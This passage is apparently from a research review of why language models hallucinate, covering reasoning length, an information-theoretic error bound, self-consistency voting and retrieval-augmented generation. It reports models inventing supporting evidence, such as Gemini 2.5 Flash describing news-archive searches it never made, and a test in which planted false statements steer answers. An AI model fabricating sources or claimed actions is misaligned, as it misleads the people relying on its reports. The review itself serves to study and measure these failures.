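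One of the questions is when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and the correct answer is 1993. At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B considered a few years between 2011 and 2014 and declined to answer. At high effort, it settled on 2005 and then wrote that it recalled seeing his name in the 2005 list on the AAAI website. It repeated this claim in several forms, with more confident wording each time, and answered 2005.

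Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and they also measured where the wrong answer first appears in the reasoning. On SimpleQA, it appears 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort. This drop is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than it looks, because the high-effort reasoning is longer. If a model names a candidate after 50 words in both cases, those 50 words are a smaller fraction of the longer text. The repeated invention of supporting details is stronger evidence.

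A model may also answer a question that it can recognise as unanswerable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that reasoning models often answered mathematics problems that lacked necessary information, although many could explain the flaw when interrupted midway through their reasoning.

The 14 models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones seem less affected by the length of their reasoning. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against a defined reference world, reports hallucination rates for GPT-5.5 of between 4.8% and 5.0% at every reasoning setting, including no reasoning.

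Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% with maximum reasoning. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which uses questions about things that do not exist, reasoning models invented answers more often than other models, but a larger reasoning allowance did not raise the rate. The cause may therefore be something else in how developers train these models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources on the question in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found none showing that a single, isolated change improved reasoning while making a model less factual.

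### A ceiling on what reasoning can recover

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any amount of reasoning can achieve. Like Kalai and colleagues, they consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays. For a question *c*, let *A* be the true answer, *M* the trained model, *T* the transcript of everything the model writes while working on the question, and *R* its final answer. These form a chain:

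$$A \;\rightarrow\; M \;\rightarrow\; T \;\rightarrow\; R$$

Each arrow marks the only route by which the truth can influence the next item.

1. The truth affects the model through the training data. After training, the weights are fixed.
2. The model generates the transcript from its weights and the question. Had the true answer been different but the training produced the same weights, every possible transcript would be exactly as likely as before.
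3. The final answer depends on the transcript, the question and perhaps some randomness, with no further access to the truth.

Mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), measures how much learning *Y* reduces one's uncertainty about *X* on average. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, holds that information about the start of such a chain can shrink at each arrow but never grow. Therefore

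$$I(A;R\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;T\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;M\mid c)$$

The final answer can carry no more information about the truth than the model already held. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a minimum error rate. If the question has *m* equally likely answers, then

$$\Pr[R\neq A\mid c]\;\ge\; 1-\frac{I(A;M\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}$$

If a fact has 1,000 possible answers, a model with no information about it must be wrong at least 1 − (log 2 / log 1,000) of the time. In bits, log 2 is 1 and log 1,000 is about 9.97, so the minimum error rate is about 90%. This bound falls as the model has more information about the fact.

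| Information the model holds | Minimum error rate, however long it reasons |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 90% |
| 3 bits | 60% |
| 6 bits | 30% |
| 9 bits | no limit from this bound |

A model that has stored 30% of such facts perfectly and has no information about the rest holds roughly three bits per fact on average. It would get about 30% right, while the bound allows up to 40%. The bound is also loose at zero bits, where it gives a minimum failure rate of 90% but pure guessing fails 99.9% of the time.

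These error rates count abstentions as errors. The minimum rate of wrong answers alone is the share of questions answered minus the highest possible accuracy. A model with no stored information that answers 30% of such questions must get at least 20% of all the questions wrong, and one that answers 80% must get at least 70% wrong. This fits the experiments, in which longer reasoning led to more attempts without much more accuracy. But the theorem does not predict the extra attempts, which Zhao and colleagues present only as an observation.

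The theorem's limit also depends on the assumption that all answers are equally likely. If nearly all alloys of a certain type had the same strength, a model could guess well without having stored anything about a particular one. More importantly, the theorem limits what a model can achieve but doesn't show how much of that it achieves without reasoning. A model could store nearly all the information and still fail to produce the answer when asked directly.

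### Reasoning as an aid to memory

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) suggests that this happens often. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with reasoning on or off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and EntityQuestions, which builds simple questions from templates. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one step.

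When up to 100 answers were sampled per question, reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. This shows that the models had stored facts they almost never produced without reasoning, although a user can't benefit directly from one right answer among 100. Questions labelled as complex gained no more than simple ones, so breaking problems into steps is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

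Part of the benefit does not depend on the reasoning's content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 0.206 with reasoning off to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so running the model in reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. The extra tokens apparently give the model more computation to find the answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler stopped helping at around 2,000 tokens and made the results worse beyond that. Earlier researchers, including Wei and colleagues in 2022, had found no benefit from filler, perhaps because their models had not been trained to reason.

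The content of the reasoning also helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered incorrectly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the facts from its reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. The model again answered correctly, but when given filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. They call this effect factual priming. Across both question sets, the recalled facts helped more than filler of the same length.

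The model generates these priming facts itself, so they may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked each one by querying Gemini 2.5 Flash again with web search switched on. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those containing at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Question difficulty could explain some of this, since hard questions make both false steps and false answers more likely. Comparing chains for the same question left a smaller gap in the same direction, although noise in the estimates could account for part of it. Yu and colleagues add that nobody inserted the false facts experimentally, so the result is an association. False steps plausibly cause false answers, but these data don't show how often.

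Reasoning that reaches a correct answer can still contain hallucinations. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for some models, up to 55% of the sentences in such reasoning were hallucinated.

### Stored facts and missing facts

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict because they mostly compare different things. Gekhman and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, while Zhao and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. When Zhao and colleagues also compared some reasoning with none, they too found that reasoning usually raised accuracy. The table gives their SimpleQA results with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for GPT-5) and with reasoning set to low.

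| Model | Right, without reasoning | Right, with reasoning | Wrong, without reasoning | Wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |

With reasoning, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 10 more right answers per hundred questions, but also 19 more wrong ones. Reasoning did not help the small Qwen model find answers, presumably because the model had stored so few of them, but it made the model abstain far more often.

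Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by separating facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. To test whether a model had stored each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and had it supply the next words. To test recall, they asked questions in different wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

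GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Reasoning reduced the share of all the facts that the leading models failed to recall from roughly 26% to 34% down to 11% to 12%. Among models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. It also recovered at most 20% of the facts that they had not stored, though some of those may be lucky guesses or facts that the storage test missed.

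This qualifies the previous section's pessimism about rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and reasoning improved its recall of those facts more than its recall of popular ones. However, even an obscure Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a single paper on a new alloy. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) also distinguishes facts that training never covered from facts that the model stored too imprecisely to reproduce. Reasoning can do little to recover either kind.

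Developers can also train models to recall better. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct trivia answers, which raised its TriviaQA score from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, which asks more obscure questions, the same training raised its score only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

Longer reasoning does help when the model can look up the information it lacks. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and varied its reasoning effort with and without a search tool. With search, more effort raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, the model wrote nearly 20 times as much reasoning at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy did not change and its rate of wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

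The theorem accounts for the difference. Search adds a second source of information to the chain, so the limit becomes the combined information in the model and the documents. Greater effort can both improve reasoning about the documents and find more of them, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

### Taking a vote

A model can also use extra computation to answer the same question several times. In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, each attempt includes some randomness, and a program keeps the most common answer. This works well for arithmetic because different mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers, while correct calculations all produce the same one.

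Voting reinforces the answer the model is most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a majority vote over 15 attempts will be right about 79% of the time. If those percentages are reversed, the vote will be right only about 21% of the time.

On factual questions, Zhao and colleagues found that voting over 15 samples improved most models' accuracy little or not at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, about four points on SimpleQA. Wrong answers fell for every model, by eight points for GPT-5 mini, but again mainly through abstention. Of the SimpleQA errors that voting removed for GPT-5 mini, 74% became abstentions and 26% became correct answers. This helps people who prefer a missing entry to a false one. It happens because a model without a firm answer tends to vary its guesses between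 samples or decline to answer.

Voting cannot catch errors that the model repeats every time. *SAC3* (2023) pointed out this weakness, and Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's default wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, voting will miss a growing share of their remaining errors. However, they sampled with fairly low randomness, which makes repetition more likely.

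Different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Fifteen samples from one model come from the same weights and context. If the engineer's paper misprints 540 MPa as 940, all 15 will agree on the wrong value. Zhao and colleagues' theorem also covers this case, since it allows any number of queries to the same model.

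### Whether reasoning adds evidence

The theorem firmly supports Xie and colleagues' third premise, because a chain of thought cannot add information that is missing from both the model's weights and its context.

Chain-of-thought reasoning can, however, help a model use evidence it already has. Suppose the paper with the misprint also reports that a sample with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres broke under a load of 54,000 newtons. Dividing the load by the area gives 540 MPa, which contradicts the printed 940. A model that copies the figure will miss the contradiction, while one that does this calculation may catch it without a second document. Reasoning may also help the model recall the usual strength of similar alloys, as a prompt about plausibility might. The premise is therefore true of new evidence but understates what a model can do with the evidence it already has.

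Evidence that a model recalls looks the same as evidence it invents. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, without access to search, for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006. In a summary of its reasoning, the model described searching news archives and finding that CNN, the *New York Times* and court summaries all gave the figure as $2 million. It had opened none of them, and the correct figure was $3,000. An engineer reading a similar passage about an alloy would see several named sources in agreement, and would have to look them up to discover that the model had never compared them.

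## Retrieval-augmented generation

Developers who do not trust the sources a model cites from memory can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to supply real ones. They can then change what the system draws on by changing the documents, without retraining the model.

Of the three mitigations, only RAG routinely brings in new evidence. But that evidence passes through several steps before the answer, and each step can lose or distort it.

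### From a collection to a cited answer

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) gives the settings of a small biomedical question-answering system that follows the usual steps.

1. A program splits the documents into chunks, because a whole document is usually too long to compare with a short question. Bal and Puhan split 40,181 passages from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, into 45,491 chunks of up to 512 tokens. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 50 tokens, so that a sentence on the boundary usually appears whole in one of them.
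2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers (1,536 in this system). Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The program stores them all in an index.
3. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the program finds the chunks whose vectors are most similar. Some systems also match words, usually with a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. This helps with drug names and gene identifiers.
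4. A second model may rerank the results. An embedding condenses a chunk before anyone has asked a question, whereas a reranker reads the question and the chunk together. That takes longer, so Bal and Puhan's reranker scores only the 30 most similar chunks and keeps ten.
5. The program writes these chunks into the prompt, with a number for each. The prompt tells the model to use nothing else, and to reply that the evidence is insufficient if the chunks don't contain enough information.
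6. The model writes the answer and cites chunks by number after each claim.

The model generates the citations along with the rest of the answer, and no program in this pipeline checks whether a cited chunk supports the claim.

Splitting a document into chunks can separate related facts. If a paper names its alloy in one chunk and reports the tensile strength in another, two pages later, a search for that alloy's strength may return only the first chunk.

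### How the original version combined documents

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched 21 million chunks of Wikipedia, each 100 words long. It read the question with one retrieved chunk at a time, then combined the results. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a retrieved document *z*,

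$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\;\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

The sum covers the *k* documents that the search ranks highest. The factor *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*) is the probability of the answer when the model reads the question with that one document. The factor *p*(*z*|*x*) is the document's weight, which depends on how well its vector **d**(*z*) matches the question's vector **q**(*x*):

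$$p(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^{\top}\mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the search returns two documents. Document A has weight 0.6 and gives the year as 1987. Document B has weight 0.4 and gives it as 1978. Reading either one, the model assigns probability 0.9 to that document's year and 0.05 to the other. Then

$$p(1987)=0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.05=0.56$$

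$$p(1978)=0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.9=0.39$$

The most probable answer is 1987, but because the formula averages across documents, a user who sees only that answer can't tell that a retrieved document contradicts it. A single smudged document that left the model unsure of the order of the last two digits could produce the same 0.56 and 0.39, so the probabilities alone aren't enough to tell that two sources disagree.

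The weights also measure how closely each document matches the question, not how reliable it is. In this example, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.85 times the difference in weight, so the answer from the better-matching document always gets the higher probability. Because the weights are exponential in the matching score, a lead of about 0.41 in that score turns an even split into 0.6 against 0.4. If rewording the question reversed the ranking, it would also reverse the answer.

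Lewis and colleagues also built a version that repeats the averaging at every token, so one answer can combine several documents. When it wrote about Ernest Hemingway, one document had the most influence as it began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. This version helps when the documents complement each other, but it doesn't detect when they disagree either.

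Later systems stopped averaging. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes an early successor, FiD, which joined the passages so that the model could draw on all of them at once. Current systems also place the passages in one context. A model given both dates for the bridge can report the conflict, but with no separate step to compare them, it can also give one date and omit the other.

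### What retrieval gains

Retrieval improved accuracy from the start. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues' RAG system answered 44.5% of questions correctly, while the best model without retrieval answered 36.6%. That model had 11 billion parameters, and the part of the RAG system that wrote the answers had 400 million. When people compared 452 pairs of generated quiz clues, they judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the clue from the same model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%.

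The gains are larger with recent products. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified to three commercial RAG products, three times each, and also tested GPT-5.4 without documents. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. They disclose this and have released the answers and the grading. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the other two columns.

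| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no documents | 28.6% | about 55% | 16.0% |
| OpenAI's product (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | about 2% | 3.3% |
| Google's product (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | about 3% | 0.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai's product (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | about 2% | 11.1% |

With retrieval, right answers more than tripled and wrong ones nearly disappeared. Neither prompting nor reasoning came close to this. Instructions to abstain removed wrong answers mostly by making the model answer fewer questions.

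However, the test was close to a best case. Do Rosario and colleagues built the collection by finding one web document for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer. A company's own files will have more gaps, and many questions will need more than one file to answer. The products also faced slightly different conditions. The researchers instructed OpenAI's and Google's products to decline if the documents lacked the answer, but not CustomGPT.ai's, because its platform doesn't accept instructions with each question.

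### Passages that are missing or insufficient

RAG can fail before the model generates any text, because the search may not return the right passage. Bal and Puhan had GPT-4o mini judge whether the retrieved chunks contained the information needed for each of 250 questions. Plain similarity search scored 0.887 out of 1 on this measure, called contextual recall, and 0.809 on contextual precision, which measures how much of the retrieved text was relevant.

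More elaborate searches did not find more of the needed evidence. Reranking raised precision to 0.852, but recall, also 0.852, was slightly lower than with plain search, possibly by chance. Searching with three rewordings of each question lowered precision to 0.671 and did not improve recall. Deliberately choosing chunks that differed from one another gave the lowest recall, 0.775, because this method sometimes discarded a passage that resembled one already chosen but held complementary evidence. It may therefore be a poor way to find a dissenting source.

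A search can also return a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which laboratory's Room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining that a 404 error means a server can't find a page is highly relevant but doesn't identify the laboratory.

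*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made this distinction precise. A question has sufficient context if the supplied text supports a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

The definition of sufficient context doesn't require the answer to be true. Joren and colleagues left out that requirement so that a system can apply the test without knowing the right answer. A paper that misprints an alloy's strength as 940 MPa therefore counts as sufficient context for a question about that strength, even though the answer is wrong.

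Contradictory text, however, counts as insufficient unless something in it settles the conflict. A sufficiency test could therefore flag the two documents about the bridge before the model answers, but only if it checks them together. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, can do that. The cheaper model that Joren and colleagues used to decide when a system should abstain reads the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens, and their program accepts the whole text if any one piece is sufficient. If the two dates were in different pieces, each piece would be judged sufficient and the program would miss the contradiction.

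Insufficient context is common in benchmarks. In MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the supplied passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions tested. The leading models of 2024 still answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly across the benchmarks, sometimes from memory, by guessing between two options, or because the passage supplied the one fact the model lacked. A rule to abstain whenever the context is insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Combining the sufficiency test with the model's own confidence worked better. Among the questions the model chose to answer, it raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

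Models also answer more often when they are given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this change is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's smaller Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and to 66.1% with insufficient context. The questions with insufficient context may have been harder, which could explain part of the rise. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a loosely relevant passage is harmless.

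### Claims that the passages do not support

Even when retrieval supplies good passages, a model can add statements that they don't support. Lawyers have particular reason to worry, since courts have sanctioned people for filing invented citations. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Magesh and colleagues that RAG systems for legal research gave erroneous output for about one query in six.

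Das and colleagues tested eight systems, pairing each of four models with each of two search methods, BM25 and an embedding model called E5. The questions covered the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR), in English, and Luxembourg's civil code, in French. They divided each answer into atomic claims and counted the answer as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or failed to support at least one claim. They then repeated the test with three of the models on 142 questions written by a legal expert. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers.

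| System | GDPR, benchmark | Civil code, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 30.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4 with E5 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 | 29.5 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with E5 | 48.3 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |

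The expert's questions confirm the weakness of the small Llama model but not which system is best, although Das and colleagues conclude that they confirm the earlier pattern. GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest hallucination rate on the civil code benchmark, but its rate was four times as high on the expert's civil-law questions, where GPT-4 did much better. Changing only the search method moved GPT-5's rate by up to 16 points, and not always in the same direction. A legal tool's published hallucination rate on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another. The models tested are now old, and newer systems may have lower rates.

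Most of the hallucinated answers contained just one bad claim. On the GDPR benchmark, GPT-5 with BM25 wrote about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of these claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, close to the 24% expected if errors were independent (1 − 0.985¹⁸). The reader of such an answer usually has to find one bad claim among about 18.

Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. It should never be higher than the main rate, but it is higher in five of the 16 benchmark results. The two rates can't come from the same set of labels, so the stricter one is hard to interpret.

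Questions with a false premise were particularly difficult. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. A search on that question returns passages about assessments and safeguards, and the model has to infer that no registry exists because the passages don't mention one. On the expert's 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR, between 11.5% and 53.9% of answers contained a hallucinated claim.

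Citations don't prevent hallucination, because a model can make up a quotation just as it can any other text. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models that were told to mark the words they quoted from the supplied text. Between 37% and 96% of the marked quotations appeared word for word in the text, depending on the model and the questions. Some of the rest may have been accurate paraphrases, but a paraphrase isn't enough for readers who need the exact wording, such as a mechanic following an aircraft manual.

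Signé and colleagues' method restricts what the model can write inside a quotation. Once the model opens one, the program sets the probability of every token to zero unless it continues an exact passage from the supplied text or closes the quotation. This raised the share of exact quotations to between 98% and 100%. The method guarantees that the quoted words exist in the supplied text, but the model still writes the surrounding sentence freely and may draw a conclusion that the quotation doesn't support.

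### Answering from memory, and giving up a correct answer

The model may also bypass the documents and answer from its parametric knowledge. Do Rosario and colleagues measured this with the 18 questions whose documents turned out not to contain the answer. A system that is supposed to answer only from its documents should decline such questions. Over three runs, or 54 trials for each product, Google's product answered 98.1% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2% and CustomGPT.ai's 16.7%. Eighteen questions are too few to separate the last two, but Google's product clearly answered more often than either.

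On questions that had answers in the collection, all three products were about equally accurate when they answered. Google's product had the highest overall accuracy because it almost never declined, so a buyer comparing accuracy alone would have chosen it. The product ran on one of Google's smaller models, so the result may not apply to Google's larger ones.

The three products gave 74 answers to questions with missing answers, and 45 were correct. These were public facts that had probably appeared in the models' training data. But Do Rosario and colleagues suspect that answering when the answer is missing would produce far more falsehoods on private files, which are absent from that data. They did not test this.

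A developer can respond by telling the model more firmly to rely on the documents. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) show the drawback of this in *RAG-Stress* when a document is wrong. They first asked 15 systems questions without documents and recorded which questions each system answered correctly. They then supplied text with one statement changed to support a particular wrong answer. In one case, the correct answer was *Tomb Raider*, but the altered text pointed to *Uncharted*, another video game.

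Each system worked under a strict instruction, which made the documents the primary source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and a permissive one, which let the model's own knowledge override them. The table shows how often each system replaced a correct answer with the planted one on TriviaQA questions, averaged over three positions of the altered statement in the text.

| System | Strict instruction | Permissive instruction |
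|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 26% |
| Search-R1 | 50% | 41% |

Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine, and three similar systems adopted the planted answer most often, even under the permissive instruction. Their training may have taught them to rely on whatever a search returns, although Zhou and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Each system also faced a different set of questions, because the test used only those it had already answered correctly.

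Across all 15 systems, the strict instruction raised the rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on three sets of questions. With unaltered documents, the instruction barely changed the average accuracy of the seven commercial and other large models on TriviaQA. In a separate test of two small models, it made them give up more correct answers without clearly helping them correct more wrong ones. Human annotators reviewed 1,000 of the altered passages and found that 88.1% met all the criteria for a valid test. Excluding the others slightly increased the effect.

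Under the strict instruction, systems also adopted the false statement more often when it came near the end of the text (37.0% of TriviaQA cases) than when it came in the middle (30.3%).

Do Rosario and colleagues treat an answer from memory as a violation, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' test, memory protects the model from a false document. The better behaviour depends on whether the user wants to know what a document contains or what is true, and one instruction can't serve both purposes.

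### Why a faithful answer may be false

Many developers judge RAG systems by faithfulness, meaning agreement with the retrieved text. This measure is convenient because a program can compute it without the correct answer. Bal and Puhan tested five versions of their biomedical system, which scored between 0.893 and 0.902 out of 1 for faithfulness. The model scored higher, 0.978, when they ran it without documents.

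Bal and Puhan recognised the result as an artefact of the scoring software, which checks for claims that contradict the context and so finds none when the context is empty. The model had not become more reliable, and their measure of how well an answer addressed the question fell from 0.658–0.701 with documents to 0.287 without them.

Software that penalises only contradictions passes every claim that the text neither supports nor refutes. A rule requiring support for every claim would have failed every factual claim the model made without documents. Two systems' faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if they were calculated using the same rule.

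Even with a better rule, faithfulness would not measure truth. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a system that changed its answer from *Tomb Raider* to *Uncharted* was faithful to the altered text but wrong. Of the answers that Do Rosario and colleagues counted as violations, 45 were true but had no support in the collection. In both cases, checking the answer against only the retrieved text would give the wrong result about whether it was true.

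### What a search on the question can miss

Xie and colleagues' fourth premise is that retrieval adds evidence before the answer but does not test the answer afterwards. The second part holds for plain RAG because generation is the last step and the answer *y* does not appear in the weight *p*(*z*|*x*). The premise does not apply to the many current products that add further searches or check the finished answer.

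The premise would matter little if a search on the question always returned the passages that could refute a wrong answer. It often does when the question is short and has one correct answer. Any passage that dates the bridge correctly refutes every other date, and it resembles the question as closely as a passage with the wrong date does. This probably explains much of RAG's success on trivia, and it is the best reply to Xie and colleagues on this point.

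The overlap is weaker when the refuting text doesn't look like an answer to the question. Suppose the journal's correction to the misprinted paper reads only "In the third column, for 940 read 540." This refutes the claim about the alloy, but it names neither the alloy nor the property, so its vector may be far from the question's. A report that gives a sample's cross-section and the load at which it broke also refutes the figure, but only after a calculation.

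The limit on the number of passages can also hide a contradiction. Bal and Puhan's system passes on ten of its 45,491 chunks, about 0.02% of the collection. If ten later papers copied the misprinted figure of 940, their chunks could fill all ten places, and the model would receive nothing from the paper that measured 540.

Long answers are even more vulnerable. The GPT-5 system that wrote 18 claims per answer about the GDPR searched on a single question. Such a system doesn't run a separate search for a claim the model adds halfway through, even if a document elsewhere in the collection plainly contradicts it.

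These arguments are based on how the search works. None of the experiments above measures how often the search fails to return a refuting passage that is in the collection, so the size of the problem remains uncertain.

A RAG system has the parts needed to look for evidence against a claim, but plain RAG never uses them on its own answer. Lewis and colleagues also gave their system claims instead of questions and trained it to decide whether Wikipedia supported each one, refuted it or did neither. It was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the same model without retrieval. In plain RAG, a contradiction comes to light only if the search happens to return conflicting passages and the model mentions the conflict in its answer.

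## When several documents are retrieved at once

A defender of RAG can accept Xie and colleagues' fourth premise and still argue that it hardly matters. Most RAG systems put five or ten passages in the context. If one contradicts the others, the model can detect this before it generates an answer, so a later check would only repeat the comparison.

This objection holds only if the model detects that two passages disagree, works out whether they really contradict each other, and takes the disagreement into account in its answer. Plain RAG does not require the model to do any of this.

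### Kinds of conflict

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about recommended vitamin D intake. The search returns a 2010 guideline that recommends 400 international units (IU) and a 2020 one that recommends 600 to 800. Plain RAG would give the model both, as with the two dates for the bridge.

This is a conflict between documents. If the search had returned only the newer guideline and the model had learned 400 IU in training, the conflict would instead be between the document and the model's parametric knowledge, as in Zhou and colleagues' test with *Tomb Raider*. Wang and Li's team built a system, also called ConflictRAG, that looks for such cases by having the model answer once with the documents and once without. Comparing the two answers gave the right verdict on 81 of 100 samples. When the answers differ, the system follows the documents.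 An engineer whose search returned only the misprinted paper would therefore get 940 MPa, even if the model had learned 540 in training.

Two documents can also disagree without either being wrong. Each vitamin D guideline may have been correct when it came out. If one covered infants and the other adults, both could be correct today. Two doctors might accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether healthy people should take supplements. An entailment check on the claims "the recommended intake is 400 IU" and "the recommended intake is 600 to 800 IU" would report a contradiction, because neither claim includes a date or an age group.

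Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sort search results into five types, each of which calls for a different response.

| Relation between the sources | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page dates the *Titanic*'s departure to 10 April 1912, another to April 1912 | Gives the answer plainly |
| Complementary information | Public transport is faster than driving in some cities and slower in others | Combines the partial answers |
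| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Sources disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describes the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | Pages of different ages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Gives the most recent figure |
| Misinformation | One page gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of a television season that began on 4 April | Ignores the wrong date |

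In the last example, another search result gives 30 May as the end of the season, so whoever wrote the mistaken page probably confused two true dates.

### Noticing a contradiction

Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, gave four models sets of documents and asked whether each set contained conflicting information. Claude 3 Sonnet generated the contradictions by taking a sentence from a document in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, writing a sentence that contradicted it and expanding this into a paragraph. The researchers inserted the paragraph either into the same document or elsewhere in the set.

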